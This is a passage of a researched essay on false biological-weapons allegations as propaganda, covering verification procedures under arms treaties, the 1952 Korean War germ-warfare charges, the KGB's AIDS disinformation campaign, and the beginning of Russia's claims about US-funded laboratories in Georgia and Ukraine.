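# False weapons alarms as propaganda, and what they do to trust in real warnings

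## What is a weapons-hazard allegation, and why is it hard to check?

In the 1980s the Soviet security service, the KGB, spread a false story that American military scientists had created the virus that causes AIDS, and many people around the world believed it, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*. In the same decade, leading American scientists doubted the true charge that the anthrax that killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 had escaped from a military laboratory. One of those scientists confirmed the leak only in the 1990s, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald.

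A *weapons-hazard allegation* is a public charge that another state has made, kept, used or carelessly released something that could cause mass harm, such as a germ, a poison gas or a stock of plutonium. The term covers accidents as well as attacks, and it applies whether or not the charge is true and whatever the accuser's motive.

*Disinformation* is false information that people spread knowing it to be false. *Diplomacy disrupted* (Sundelson, Gronvall and colleagues, 2025), a study of Russian charges at a treaty conference, adds an intention to cause harm. The definition here leaves that out because it is already hard to establish what someone knew. *Active measure* was the Soviet services' name for a covert political operation, which might involve forged documents or planted news stories. The broader term *covert influence operation* means any attempt to sway a public debate while hiding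 who is behind it, even if every statement made is true. A *genuine warning* is an alarm whose sender believes it and has real evidence for it, whether or not the sender also gains from it. A genuine warning can still turn out to be false.

### Four kinds of alarm

An alarm is *invented* when its sender knows that the hazard does not exist, as with the KGB's story about AIDS. It is *mistaken* when the sender believes in a hazard that does not exist. Disease outbreaks in or near a war easily give rise to mistaken alarms. *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* (Brackmann, Blasse and colleagues, 2025) describes two outbreaks that raised suspicions of deliberate release: Legionnaires' disease in a Polish city that served as a hub for aid to Ukraine, and Ebola in Uganda. Local health agencies found that both had natural origins. Some people who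 spread the rumours may have known that they were false, but outsiders can rarely establish this.

An alarm is *true but exploited* when the hazard is real but the sender uses the alarm for some other purpose, such as isolating a rival or winning a budget. The Reagan administration made Sverdlovsk one of the main points in its indictment of the Soviet Union, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The hazard was real, because the anthrax had come from the laboratory. An alarm is *true and sincere* when the hazard is real and the sender raises it to get something done about it. An example would be a government that reports a leak across the border because its own people live downwind.

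An accuser's motive doesn't settle whether an allegation is true. Proof that the accuser wanted a pretext for war doesn't show what is in the accused laboratory's freezers. Sincerity doesn't settle it either, because a minister may repeat in good faith what an intelligence service got wrong. A motive to lie is a reason to ask for more than the accuser's word, but it justifies little else. Sorting alarms into the four kinds is mostly work for historians, because an invented alarm and a sincere one may rest on the same satellite photograph and the same anonymous witness when they are first announced.

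### Why biological charges are easy to make and hard to refute

*Converging and emerging threats to health security* points out that all the agents American planners place in "category A", the most dangerous potential agents of bioterrorism, also occur in nature, except smallpox. Koblentz (2004), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, notes that a cloud of germs is invisible, tasteless and odorless, that an attacker can spray it from several miles upwind, and that the early symptoms of most of the diseases concerned are unspecific. Koblentz was explaining how an attacker achieves surprise, but the same facts help a false accuser, who can point to a natural outbreak and say that a hidden attack would look the same.

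Brackmann and colleagues list several signs that an outbreak may not be natural, including first cases that appear in scattered places with nearly identical germ genomes, unusually high death rates, and an agent that is out of place for the region or season. None of these is conclusive alone. A rare agent may suggest a crime, but *Natural outbreaks and bioterrorism* gives the counterexample of the Rajneesh sect, which used a common salmonella in its attacks, while the feared Ebola virus has caused large natural epidemics in West Africa. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* also advises against treating genomic data alone as proof of an accident or an attack. Researchers have tried scoring checklists, of which the Grunow and Finke criteria are the best known, but when applied to historical events, these criteria tended to miss epidemics that people had caused.

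Charges about laboratories pose a different problem from charges about outbreaks, because the legality of the work depends on intent. Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the main ban on germ weapons, forbids states to make or keep biological agents unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people against it, justifies both the kind of agent and the amount. The words "research", "offensive" and "defensive" do not appear in the article, as FAS's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* notes. Whether a vial of anthrax is lawful therefore depends on what its owner means to do with it. Vaccine developers and weapons developers both grow the bacterium and infect animals with it. Threat assessment, in which scientists explore a germ's potential as a weapon in order to prepare defences, falls in a wide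 grey area between permitted and prohibited activity, according to *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*.

Biological weapons plants are hard to identify from the outside. Koblentz cites an American government estimate from 1993 that a simple fermentation plant suitable for making biological agents would cost $10 million, compared with tens of millions for a nerve-agent plant and hundreds of millions for a plant that makes the explosive material for nuclear bombs. In 1999 an American defence agency spent $1.6 million building a small facility that could have produced biological agents. On Rorotoko, a website where authors discuss their books, Koblentz adds that offensive programmes lack easily detectable signatures. A satellite image therefore gives an analyst much less evidence of a biological weapons plant than of a uranium enrichment plant.

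Secrecy also makes these allegations hard to check. A state with a weapons programme hides it through denial and deception, but a state with only a defensive programme also has reasons to keep visitors out, since its results show which germs its vaccines fail to stop. Refusing access is therefore consistent with either kind of programme. The accuser will often withhold its best evidence to protect the spy or the intercept that supplied it. Koblentz concluded that states tend to misjudge both the biological capabilities and the intentions of their opponents.

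An accuser can make the charge in a speech, but the accused state has to prove that something does not exist. If it opens one laboratory, the visit shows only that this laboratory was clean that day, and the accuser can name another. *The BTWC Confronting False Allegations And Disinformation* (BTWC is another abbreviation for the same treaty) describes how an accuser who keeps raising new concerns can make an adequate answer impossible. An honest accuser also struggles to prove its case, because a guilty state can offer an innocent explanation for every fermenter and locked door.

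### What the procedures can and cannot do

The BWC, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Paxton and Yassif, in a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, say it is hard to know whether a country's activities are legitimate because of this lack of monitoring and because modern biology can be used for both peaceful and hostile purposes. Members are supposed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but nobody verifies them. Governments spent years negotiating a protocol that would have included a way to investigate alleged use, but gave up without agreement in August 2001. They are negotiating again, and in August 2026 a working group was still discussing compliance and verification, with five negotiating days left to finish its report for a 2027 review conference, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing.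 The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

A member with a complaint can turn first to Article V, under which the parties undertake to consult one another and cooperate in solving "any problems" that arise under the treaty. Two governments may consult privately, or any member can request a *formal consultative meeting* open to all members. Lentzos and Littlewood (2022) describe Article V as generally meant for discussing a matter before anyone takes it to the UN Security Council. Members agreed in 1991 to hold an informal meeting on procedure within 30 days of a request and the formal meeting within 60, according to *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. A member may also ask for specialised assistance without the risk of a veto in the Security Council. But the process has no budget of its own and no settled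 rule on who chairs it, and the meeting cannot send anyone into a laboratory. The two sides present their evidence and other members comment. UNIDIR doubts that this will persuade governments that have already made up their minds.

Under Article VI of the BWC, a member that finds another in breach may lodge a complaint with the Security Council, with "all possible evidence" and a request that the Council consider it. If the Council opens an investigation, every party to the treaty has undertaken to cooperate, and the Council must tell them the results. In principle this is the strongest of the BWC's procedures, because it covers any breach, including secret development and stockpiling. However, the Council is not obliged to act, and Brackmann and colleagues note that it has no mechanism to use if it does. Any of the five permanent members can also veto an investigation, even of itself.

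A third route lies outside the treaty. Under the *UN Secretary-General's mechanism*, any UN member can report an alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons, and the Secretary-General can investigate without waiting for the Security Council. The General Assembly first asked for such investigations in 1982 and set up the present mechanism in 1987. The United Nations' *Mechanisms Available to States Parties to Investigate the Alleged Use* (2004) lays out the steps:

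- The Secretary-General weighs how complete and credible the report is, and may ask the accuser for more, which is due within 36 hours.
- The decision on whether to send a team to the site should follow within 24 hours of the final submission, and the team should leave within 48 hours of that decision.
- Inspectors interview witnesses and take samples, and laboratories that governments have nominated in advance analyse them.
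- The final report goes to the Secretary-General and may record the personal views of individual inspectors beside the joint conclusions.

The guidelines only recommend that states grant access, so a refusal is quite possible. If the state concerned does refuse, the Secretary-General can look for evidence in neighbouring countries.

The mechanism has no standing staff of inspectors. Instead, the UN's disarmament office keeps lists of experts and laboratories to call on, according to UNODA's *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*. Brackmann and colleagues judged the arrangement ready to deploy after a ten-day field exercise in Berlin in 2022, in which 19 experts from 16 countries investigated an imaginary outbreak of plague. They had helped to organise or evaluate the exercise, and they also reported that each mission must obtain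 its specialised equipment beforehand. More fundamentally, the mandate covers only the use of these weapons, so it excludes allegations that a rival is secretly developing germ weapons or that its laboratory has had an accident.

Chemical weapons have a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which began work in 1997 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its members declare their stocks and relevant factories, and its inspectors visit them. A member can also demand a *challenge inspection* of a suspect site on another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, though the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote. The OPCW has also taken over the investigation of alleged chemical attacks, except in countries outside the treaty. For Syria, a fact-finding mission establishes whether someone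 used a chemical weapon, and a separate team then works out who did. A government can still withhold its files from investigators, though doing so breaches the treaty, as the Saudi Gazette reported of Syria.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can measure the material it monitors. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material. IAEA inspectors check these accounts by measuring the material, and they use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. The agency treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb, so inspectors can judge whether a gap in the accounts is large enough to matter. Bacteria cannot be tracked this way because anyone with a single vial can grow more. The IAEA's weak point is material that a state never declared. To address this, many states have accepted an additional protocol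 that gives inspectors wider access, but the agency cannot force a state to let them in. Its governing board can report a state to the Security Council, where the veto again applies.

### The chain of claims

When no inspector can settle a charge, governments judge it by what they know of the accuser. *Discounting* means giving an alarm less weight because of who raised it or what they said before. Many writers fear that false charges lead governments to discount true ones. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warned in 2024 that false biological alarms cause fatigue and reduce concern about verified cases. In The MIT Press Reader, the historian Douglas Selvage argued that American politicians' unsupported claims about Covid-19 and a laboratory in Wuhan had made people in other countries less willing to listen to well-founded criticism of China. This was Selvage's judgement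 as a historian, not a measured effect.

The fear is justified only if four claims are all true. The first is that states raise false alarms. The second is that other states remember those alarms as false. This is less certain than it sounds, because officials leave their posts and some people still believe the allegations, such as the claim that the Pentagon made AIDS.

Next, the memory of false alarms must lower belief in later ones. A *cry-wolf effect* is a weaker response to an alarm because of earlier false ones. How far belief ought to fall depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the alarm if the hazard is real divided by its probability if the hazard is not. If a government would raise the same alarm in either case, the ratio is one and the alarm gives no information about whether the hazard is real. The accused may also benefit from the *liar's dividend*, the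 advantage gained by calling a true charge fake when everyone knows that fakes are common.

Finally, some of the later alarms must be true, because discounting a false alarm does no damage.

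## How did the Soviet Union and its allies build false germ-weapon charges?

Secret files that surfaced after the Cold War let historians see how two false alarms were built. In 1952 China, North Korea and the Soviet Union accused the United States of spreading plague and cholera in the Korean War. In the 1980s the KGB spread the story that the Pentagon had created AIDS. For the Korean War charge, the accusers had to produce evidence of attacks that had not happened, and they used insects, corpses and confessions. The KGB had an easier task because AIDS was a real and frightening epidemic, and it only had to invent a false origin for the disease.

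### Korea: insects in the snow

The Korean charges drew on a real crime. During the Second World War, Unit 731, a Japanese army unit in Manchuria, experimented on prisoners and spread disease among the Chinese population. American officials later spared its leaders from prosecution in return for their research results. The Soviet Union put members of the Japanese programme on trial in Khabarovsk in December 1949, and *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote in its coverage that the United States was preparing new crimes of the same kind. Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control researcher at the University of Maryland, treats this as groundwork for the Korean charges and sets out the chronology in *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (2016).

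On 8 May 1951 North Korea's foreign minister accused the United States of spreading smallpox the previous winter. That campaign faded by the summer, but a much larger one began on 22 February 1952, when the same minister told the United Nations that American aircraft had dropped infected insects over North Korea. China's foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, endorsed the charge two days later, and on 8 March he claimed that 448 aircraft had dropped germ-carrying insects over north-east China in six days. The list of alleged carriers grew to include eighteen species of insects and spiders, as well as clams and voles. For a month that spring the charges took up a quarter of Soviet media coverage, and millions of people marched in protest in the Soviet bloc and Western Europe.

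The United States immediately asked for an outside inquiry. The International Committee of the Red Cross applied four times to send a team, and the World Health Organization offered help with epidemics. China and North Korea rejected or ignored every offer, and China claimed that the visitors would only collect intelligence on how well the germs had worked. Ten members of the Security Council then voted for a Red Cross investigation, but the Soviet Union vetoed the resolution (Leitenberg, 2008, *False Allegations of U.S. Biological Weapons Use during the Korean War*). In April 1953 the General Assembly voted 51 to 5 to set up its own commission, but China and North Korea would not cooperate and it achieved nothing.

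The accusers invited sympathisers instead. A delegation of left-wing lawyers came in March 1952 and repeated the charges. The International Scientific Commission, which followed that summer, carried more weight because its chairman was Joseph Needham, an eminent British scientist and a Marxist who had looked into Japanese germ warfare in China during the war. Its 669-page report found the United States guilty, but the members did no fieldwork and judged specimens and witnesses that Chinese officials brought to them. An interviewer asked Needham how he could be sure that some plague samples came from an unusual swarm of voles, as the Chinese said. Needham had no proof and replied, "We accepted the word of the Chinese scientists."

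Captured American airmen supplied the most striking testimony. *People's China* printed statements from nineteen of them in *Depositions of Nineteen Captured U.S. Airmen on Their Participation in Germ Warfare* (1953) and called the evidence irrefutable. Leitenberg counts about 25 confessions, but according to Time's *A Story of Blood*, the American delegate Charles Mayo told the UN that China had accused at least 107 airmen, of whom 36 signed confessions and 40 refused. The men who confessed described bombs, insects and briefings at length and used phrases from Chinese propaganda. All of them retracted their confessions once they were home.

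The psychologist Albert Biderman studied the returned prisoners for the US Air Force. According to Bryn Mawr College's *Albert Biderman*, interrogators isolated the men, kept them freezing cold or refused to let them sleep until they said what their captors wanted to hear. A senior officer stated, in a document that the United Nations circulated, that the Chinese already had a schedule of invented operations and that his own confession had to fit it. This would explain why the confessions agreed on dates and targets.

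### What the Soviet files contain

In January 1998 twelve documents from the Soviet presidential archive reached Western historians through a Japanese newspaper correspondent. Eleven date from April to June 1953, just after Stalin's death, when the security chief Lavrenti Beria was looking into the germ-weapon charges. Soviet advisers who had served in North Korea explained to him in writing what they had done.

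*Explanatory Note from Glukhov to L.P. Beria* (1953) recounts how Soviet advisers helped the North Koreans create "false areas of exposure". They also set off explosions near the visiting scientists and sounded false air-raid alarms to frighten them into leaving. In *Explanatory Note from Lt. Gen. V.N. Razuvaev to L.P. Beria* (1953), the Soviet ambassador lists staged plague regions, staged burials, and trips to China to fetch germs. In *Memorandum from L.P. Beria to G.M. Malenkov and to the Presidium* (1953), Beria told the other Soviet leaders that the organisers had infected two Koreans under sentence of death and later poisoned one of them.

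On 2 May 1953 the Soviet leadership told Mao Zedong that the "accusations against the Americans were fictitious." It recommended that China drop the subject at the UN (*Resolution of the Presidium of the USSR Council of Ministers*, 1953, Wilson Center Digital Archive).

These accounts conflict in places. Glukhov said the scientists were in North Korea amid explosions, while Razuvaev wrote that they never came to the North Korean areas and that no mines had gone off. Both men were answering to Beria, the police chief, and had good reason to shift blame. Beria was fighting Nikita Khrushchev for power and could use the scandal against a rival's protégés. *Protocol No 6 of the Meeting of the Presidium* (1953), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records the leadership's decision of 24 April, which called for Razuvaev's dismissal.

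Leitenberg makes other arguments that the charges were a hoax. The United States had no germ weapon for use against people until the end of 1954, after the war. The only agent it produced during the war was wheat rust, a crop disease that the accusers never mentioned. China counted 955 germ-dropping flights over its north-east in about a month, yet neither China nor North Korea claimed to have shot down an aircraft with germ weapons on board.

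In 2013 a Chinese journal published a memoir by Wu Zhili, who had run the Chinese army's health service in Korea and had died in 2008. Wu called the germ-weapon affair a "false alarm". He wrote that it began on 29 January 1952 with a report of insects in the snow around Chinese trenches. His laboratory could not grow any dangerous bacteria from the insects and found nobody who had fallen suspiciously ill. When Wu reported this, the Chinese commander, Peng Dehuai, accused him of speaking for the enemy and then told him to set up a disease-prevention office. Before the foreign scientists arrived, one of Wu's assistants made a five-day trip to fetch two tubes of plague culture.

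### The writers who still defend the charges

Powell, in *On the Biological Warfare "Hoax" Thesis*, calls the 1998 documents "copies of copies of copies" that nobody can trace to an archive, and considers forgery the likeliest explanation. Powell raises the same doubt about Wu's memoir, because no outsider has examined the manuscript, and notes that autopsy and laboratory reports in the scientific commission's volume contradict it. Powell argues that the confessions share too much technical detail to have been invented and vary too much in style to have been dictated, and that the men retracted them out of fear, after American authorities threatened them with courts martial. The blogger kayej, in *CIA, MKULTRA and the Cover-up of U.S. Germ Warfare*, adds that the Pentagon had told flyers they could give captors whatever operational information they thought necessary, so that they would avoid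 torture.

Other arguments rest on what the Chinese side did at the time. Mao and Zhou asked Stalin for vaccines, fighter aircraft and 600 tons of the insecticide DDT, which Powell takes as proof that they believed in the attacks. A 2021 essay in CounterPunch draws on American intercepts of Chinese and North Korean military messages, which the CIA released in 2013. In these messages, units reported germ attacks through their own secret channels, where propaganda would seem to have no purpose.

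The objection about copies was reasonable in 1998, but it has weakened since. In 2010 a Russian archive published the full text of Mao's cable to Stalin of 21 February 1952. Historians had previously seen only a fragment. Leitenberg also reproduces two records from another Russian archive confirming that the Soviet leadership discussed the matter on 24 April 1953. One lists memoranda by Beria and the foreign minister, Molotov, with the same dates as the copied documents.

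The intercepts show that soldiers reported attacks, but Wu described a message in the first days that alerted every unit and required prompt reports of anything similar. Tens of thousands of soldiers searching for insects would have found some whether or not an aircraft had dropped them, so their reports hardly help show whether attacks took place. Mao's orders for vaccine would show at most that he believed the reports, and China faced real epidemics at the front in any case. The detail in the confessions is weak evidence if interrogators supplied it. The defenders still lack an American order for an attack, or an American weapon that carried any of the diseases in question.

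The charges were therefore almost certainly false, but they may have started with a mistaken report from nervous troops at the front, which officials then backed with planted evidence. The Soviet adviser Selivanov (1953), in *Explanatory Note from Lieutenant Selivanov to L.P. Beria*, wrote that North Korea's leaders seemed to believe what the Chinese had told them. Leitenberg thinks any honest mistake lasted about a week at most, and has not been able to establish whether the idea for the campaign came from Beijing or Moscow. China has never publicly withdrawn the 1952 accusation, though in 2008 a Chinese military historian softened it to the statement that "we cannot deny" American use.

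### A letter in an Indian newspaper

Communist governments made similar charges after the United States gave up its germ weapons. In 1981 Cuba blamed the CIA for an outbreak of dengue fever. The following year the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* accused an American-run research centre in Lahore, Pakistan, of breeding mosquitoes to spread disease. The story was unfounded, but it caused enough anger to drive the centre's director out of the country, according to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver*.

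Soviet germ-weapon propaganda first used AIDS in July 1983 (historians differ on whether it was the 16th or 17th), two years after American doctors first described the disease. The *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper with Soviet funding, printed a front-page letter from an anonymous "well-known American scientist and anthropologist". The letter blamed AIDS on Pentagon experiments at Fort Detrick, an army research base in Maryland, and claimed that the Americans were taking such work to Pakistan, from where the disease could reach India. The political scientist Thomas Rid judged that about a fifth of the text was forgery and the rest fact. The letter drew little attention, and the KGB did not take up the story again for two years.

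The earliest firm evidence of the full campaign is a KGB telegram of 7 September 1985, which the historian Christopher Nehring found in the archives of Bulgaria's former security service. The Wilson Center's *Operation "Denver"*, by Nehring and Douglas Selvage, includes a translation. In the telegram, the KGB asked its Bulgarian partners to help "create a favorable opinion for us abroad" that AIDS had come from secret American weapons experiments that went out of control. As support, it told them that the press of developing countries, "in particular India", had already reported facts about the Pentagon's part. It was referring to the *Patriot* letter, which Selvage and Nehring suspect the KGB had written itself.

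The same reference appeared in public on 30 October 1985, when *Literaturnaya Gazeta* published "Panic in the West", an article that repeated the Fort Detrick story and cited the *Patriot* as a source. An editor abroad who looked up the citation would have found that a real Indian newspaper had printed the claim two years earlier, with no sign of its Soviet origin.

### A professor's theory

The story still lacked a scientist willing to be named until Jakob Segal, a retired biologist in East Berlin, took it up. He and his wife Lilli, also a scientist, wrote a study that presented the accusation as a biological argument. They held that the AIDS virus could not have passed to people from animals by accident. They proposed that researchers at Fort Detrick had used new genetic engineering methods to join two existing viruses, one of which infects sheep. In their account, the army then tested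 the result on prisoners, who spread it after their release. Later research disproved their first claim by showing that the virus did cross to humans from other primates in Africa.

In August and September 1986, leaders of the Non-Aligned Movement, the group of states outside the Cold War alliances, met in Harare, Zimbabwe. Delegates and journalists received copies of the Segals' study in a brochure entitled "AIDS: USA home-made evil, NOT out of AFRICA". The Segals' claim that the United States had created AIDS had a professor's authority behind it, and it suited a meeting in Africa. Leading Western scientists were arguing, on evidence that was still thin, that AIDS had come from Africa, and many Africans heard this as an attempt to blame them for the epidemic.

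African journalists reported the theory, and within weeks it had spread through newspapers in Africa and India. In October 1986 the *Sunday Express*, a British tabloid, became the first large Western outlet to run a story based on Segal's claims. More than forty articles about the allegations appeared around the world in the first three months of 1987. On 30 March the American network CBS reported the Soviet accusation on its evening news without any comment from the US government.

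Lewis, in *What a Soviet AIDS campaign tells us about disinformation strategies*, describes how the story spread in Australia, one of about 80 countries it reached. The *Canberra Times* published a short item on 1 April 1987, sourced to the Soviet news agency Tass. In May a student newspaper in Sydney printed a much longer article arguing that the virus was man-made, adapted from the left-leaning West German daily *taz*. The Australian version told readers that the East German government did not share Segal's opinions at all. This made Segal look like a dissenter, when East German intelligence was promoting the theory. In 2020 *taz* apologised for its part in spreading the story.

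KGB officers were pleased to note that some of this coverage appeared without their prompting. But the Soviet press agency Novosti also distributed the story abroad, and Bulgarian and Czechoslovak officers spread leaflets around American bases in NATO countries. They encouraged local newspapers to report, falsely, that the troops had high rates of infection and were passing AIDS to local people.

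### Rumour, fact and authority

The idea that the US government had made AIDS was circulating before the KGB took it up. By 1983 some gay Americans were accusing the government of creating the virus to kill them, after decades of discrimination and a slow official response to the epidemic. Similar rumours spread among Black Americans as it became clear that they too were suffering disproportionately. Selvage told The MIT Press Reader that the KGB added a precise location to these existing theories.

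Fort Detrick was a shrewd choice because much of what the story said about it was true. The base had been the centre of the American germ-weapons programme until President Nixon ended the programme in 1969. In the 1980s it housed the army's institute for research on dangerous infections and laboratories of the National Cancer Institute. A sceptical journalist could quickly confirm all of this, but could not check the claim that somebody at the base had built the virus. Fort Detrick's staff could deny that claim but, like the staff of any accused laboratory, could not disprove it.

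Segal's study added technical language that few reporters could judge. It also gave them someone to quote, so they could report the charge as one side of a scientific debate. A newspaper with no sympathy for Moscow could print that story, even though it would have thrown away a KGB statement.

The rumours and the propaganda then reinforced each other, as the KGB cited American conspiracy theorists and they cited texts that came from the KGB. The far-right US presidential candidate Lyndon LaRouche led an organisation with its own version, in which Soviet agents had engineered the virus at Fort Detrick. His followers and Moscow attacked each other in public, but each seems to have borrowed details from the other's account.

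### Why the campaign wound down

In 1981, before AIDS became an issue, the American government set up the Active Measures Working Group to counter Soviet disinformation. Officials from several agencies collected and published examples of forgeries and planted stories. AIDS became one of the group's main subjects, and the State Department issued a report on the Soviet AIDS campaign in 1987. On 23 October of that year, Secretary of State George Shultz raised the matter with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. A week later, the Soviet newspaper *Izvestiya* printed an article in which two Soviet scientists denied that AIDS was man-made.

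This sequence suggests that exposure worked, and Selvage believes it did over the long run, because it discredited Soviet press agencies and made them riskier to use. But the Soviet Union also had reason to stop because AIDS was spreading at home, and Soviet doctors needed accurate information about where it came from and how people caught it. The KGB may also have felt it had little left to gain. In a 1987 telegram to the Bulgarians, it described the first task, spreading the story through the mass media, as accomplished. The timing suggests that Shultz's protest hastened the retreat, but these events don't show how long the campaign would have lasted without it.

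The retreat was also incomplete, as East German officers kept promoting the theory after October 1987. They later took credit for helping to pay for a documentary shown on West German public television in 1989 and Britain's Channel Four in 1990, but the film's makers strenuously deny this. In 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russia's new foreign intelligence service, admitted that the KGB had been behind the story.

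The story stayed in use even after the admission. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, Russian outlets claimed that the United States, Britain and apartheid South Africa had engineered the virus to kill Black Africans. In February 2018 the French service of the Russian agency Sputnik cited Segal's theory again. Russia's later claims about laboratories in Ukraine followed the same pattern.

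### How much of it was the Stasi's work?

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, certainly took part. Its foreign intelligence branch registered the operation on 17 July 1986. In September it promised the Bulgarians a "scientific study", evidently the Segals', that would stir up anti-American feeling and start political arguments inside the United States. Wolfgang Mutz, the deputy head of the disinformation department, hinted that the branch had helped photocopy and distribute the Harare brochure.

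The Stasi's role in Segal's research is much less clear. Mutz told the Bulgarians that the service had somehow drawn Segal to the subject, but Segal always said he began the work on his own initiative in the summer of 1985. Stasi files list one or both of the Segals as "contact persons" under the codename "Diagnosis", a status that did not require them to know whom they were dealing with. The files also record at least one piece of advice to Segal about the study, but not whether he followed it. About 90 per cent of the foreign branch's files disappeared in 1989 and 1990, including the dossier on this operation, so the question may stay open. East Carolina University says that the Stasi helped Segal, but that he seems to have genuinely believed the theory and defended it until his death in 1995.

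Intelligence officers also have a motive to exaggerate their successes, to allies at the time and to journalists afterwards. In *Disinformation Squared* (2013), Erhard Geissler and Robert Hunt Sprinkle examined claims that the Stasi had masterminded the campaign and were sceptical of them. Selvage and Nehring give the Stasi a larger role, as the KGB's main partner from 1986. Both accounts treat the KGB as the campaign's originator.

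The popular name for the campaign, "Operation INFEKTION", is probably a mistake. It comes from Günter Bohnsack, a former Stasi officer whose office had no direct part in the AIDS work. Selvage and Nehring did not find the name in the Bulgarian or East German files on AIDS. The Stasi's codename was "Denver", perhaps because an officer confused Denver with Fort Detrick, or had been watching the American soap opera *Dynasty*, which West German television showed as *Denver-Clan*. The name "INFEKTION" spread through an article in a CIA journal and a *New York Times* video series, and it now dominates internet searches about the campaign.

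### Who believed it, and did it do harm?

Surveys taken years after the campaign ended found that many Black Americans thought AIDS was man-made. In 1990 the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, a civil rights organisation, questioned 1,056 Black church members in five cities. About 35 per cent regarded AIDS as a form of genocide, and about a third thought it came from a germ-warfare laboratory. *Are HIV/AIDS Conspiracy Beliefs a Barrier to HIV Prevention Among African Americans?* (Laura Bogart and Sheryl Thorburn, 2005) reported on a national telephone survey of 500 Black Americans aged 15 to 44. About 48 per cent agreed that HIV was man-made, 27 per cent that a government laboratory had produced AIDS, and 12 per cent that the CIA had created and spread it.

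Among the men in Bogart and Thorburn's sample, those who held these conspiracy beliefs more strongly viewed condoms more negatively and used them less consistently, even after the researchers allowed for differences in social background. Nicoli Nattrass, a South African economist whom Selvage and Nehring quote, sums up research from the United States and South Africa that links the beliefs with unsafe sex, missed HIV tests and failure to keep taking medicine.

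Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president from 1999 to 2008, and his health minister came to believe several AIDS conspiracy theories they had found on the internet, including the Fort Detrick story. Their government held back effective drugs, and by one estimate the delay contributed to as many as 300,000 additional deaths. The KGB's story was only one influence on Mbeki, who also rejected mainstream medical science on AIDS, so the campaign cannot simply be blamed for these deaths.

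The surveys cannot separate the KGB's effect from other influences either. They have no baseline, because nobody had measured belief before the *Patriot* letter, which appeared when the disease had been known for only two years. Respondents were asked whether AIDS was man-made or came from a government laboratory, and a person who had heard only the American rumours of 1983 could have said yes to both.

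Black Americans also had strong reasons of their own to suspect the government. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched syphilis progress in Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without giving them effective treatment, even after penicillin was known to cure it. Someone who knew this history might well believe that the government had made AIDS and also stay away from its clinics. Distrust would then cause both the belief and the behaviour, and the two would appear together in a survey even if the belief had no effect on anyone's health.

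Selvage and Nehring suggest a partial way around the problem. Rumours of a government plot existed without Soviet help, but the KGB made Fort Detrick famous as the place where the virus was supposedly made. A version of the story that names the base was therefore probably influenced by the KGB, at least indirectly. A survey could ask believers where they think the virus was made and where they heard it. The answers would show how far the KGB's version had spread, though some people who repeated it would have believed in a government plot anyway.

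## How did Russia turn laboratories in Ukraine into a weapons charge?

The KGB set its AIDS story at a real army base. Russia's charge against Ukraine drew on more facts. Ukraine had dozens of laboratories, some holding very dangerous germs, supported by Pentagon money and a signed agreement. Russian officials could describe much of this accurately. They then claimed, without good evidence, that the laboratories were part of a weapons programme.

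### What the laboratories were for

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left weapons, germ collections and badly paid weapons scientists spread across fifteen countries. That year the United States began *Cooperative Threat Reduction*, a programme that secures or destroys dangerous weapons and materials in former Soviet states and supports laboratories there. American officials feared that scientists who had lost their income and status would sell their skills abroad, according to *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023). Russia was a partner in the wider effort, and in 1994 it joined the United States, Japan and the European Union in founding a centre in Moscow that gave former weapons experts civilian research. President Dmitry Medvedev announced Russia's withdrawal in 2010.

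On 29 August 2005, the Pentagon and Ukraine's health ministry signed an agreement meant to stop the spread of germs and expertise "that could be Used in the Development of Biological Weapons". The quoted words come from the end of the agreement's title, and they look damning out of context. DTRA, the Pentagon agency responsible for the work, says the Pentagon has paid for better security at laboratories that keep germ collections and has helped Ukraine detect and report outbreaks. DTRA says 46 sites have received support. It denies sponsoring any *gain-of-function* research, which means experiments that give a germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily.

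PolitiFact points out that Ukraine owns and runs all 46 sites, which include health facilities and diagnostic centres as well as laboratories. In 2022 the Pentagon said it had spent about $200 million on them since 2005, an average of a little over $4 million a site. NTD's *US Funded More Than 40 Biolabs in Ukraine, Declassified Documents Show* repeats the $200 million figure.

Some of these laboratories did keep dangerous germs. Ukraine had inherited Soviet collections, and diagnostic laboratories need samples of rare diseases so that their staff can recognise them. Stored anthrax was therefore to be expected.

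### First Georgia, then Ukraine

Zanders thinks the Russian campaign probably began in Georgia early in 2008, a few months before Russia invaded. It intensified after 2011, when an American-funded public health laboratory opened outside Tbilisi, the capital. The laboratory was later renamed the Lugar Center after Richard Lugar, an American senator and a main sponsor of the threat reduction programme. In March 2011 a blog post was already linking the laboratory to germ weapons and "secret ops". A year later the head of Russia's consumer-health agency accused Georgia of sabotaging Russia with swine fever. Georgia responded openly and hosted a visit by foreign experts in 2018, but the accusations continued.

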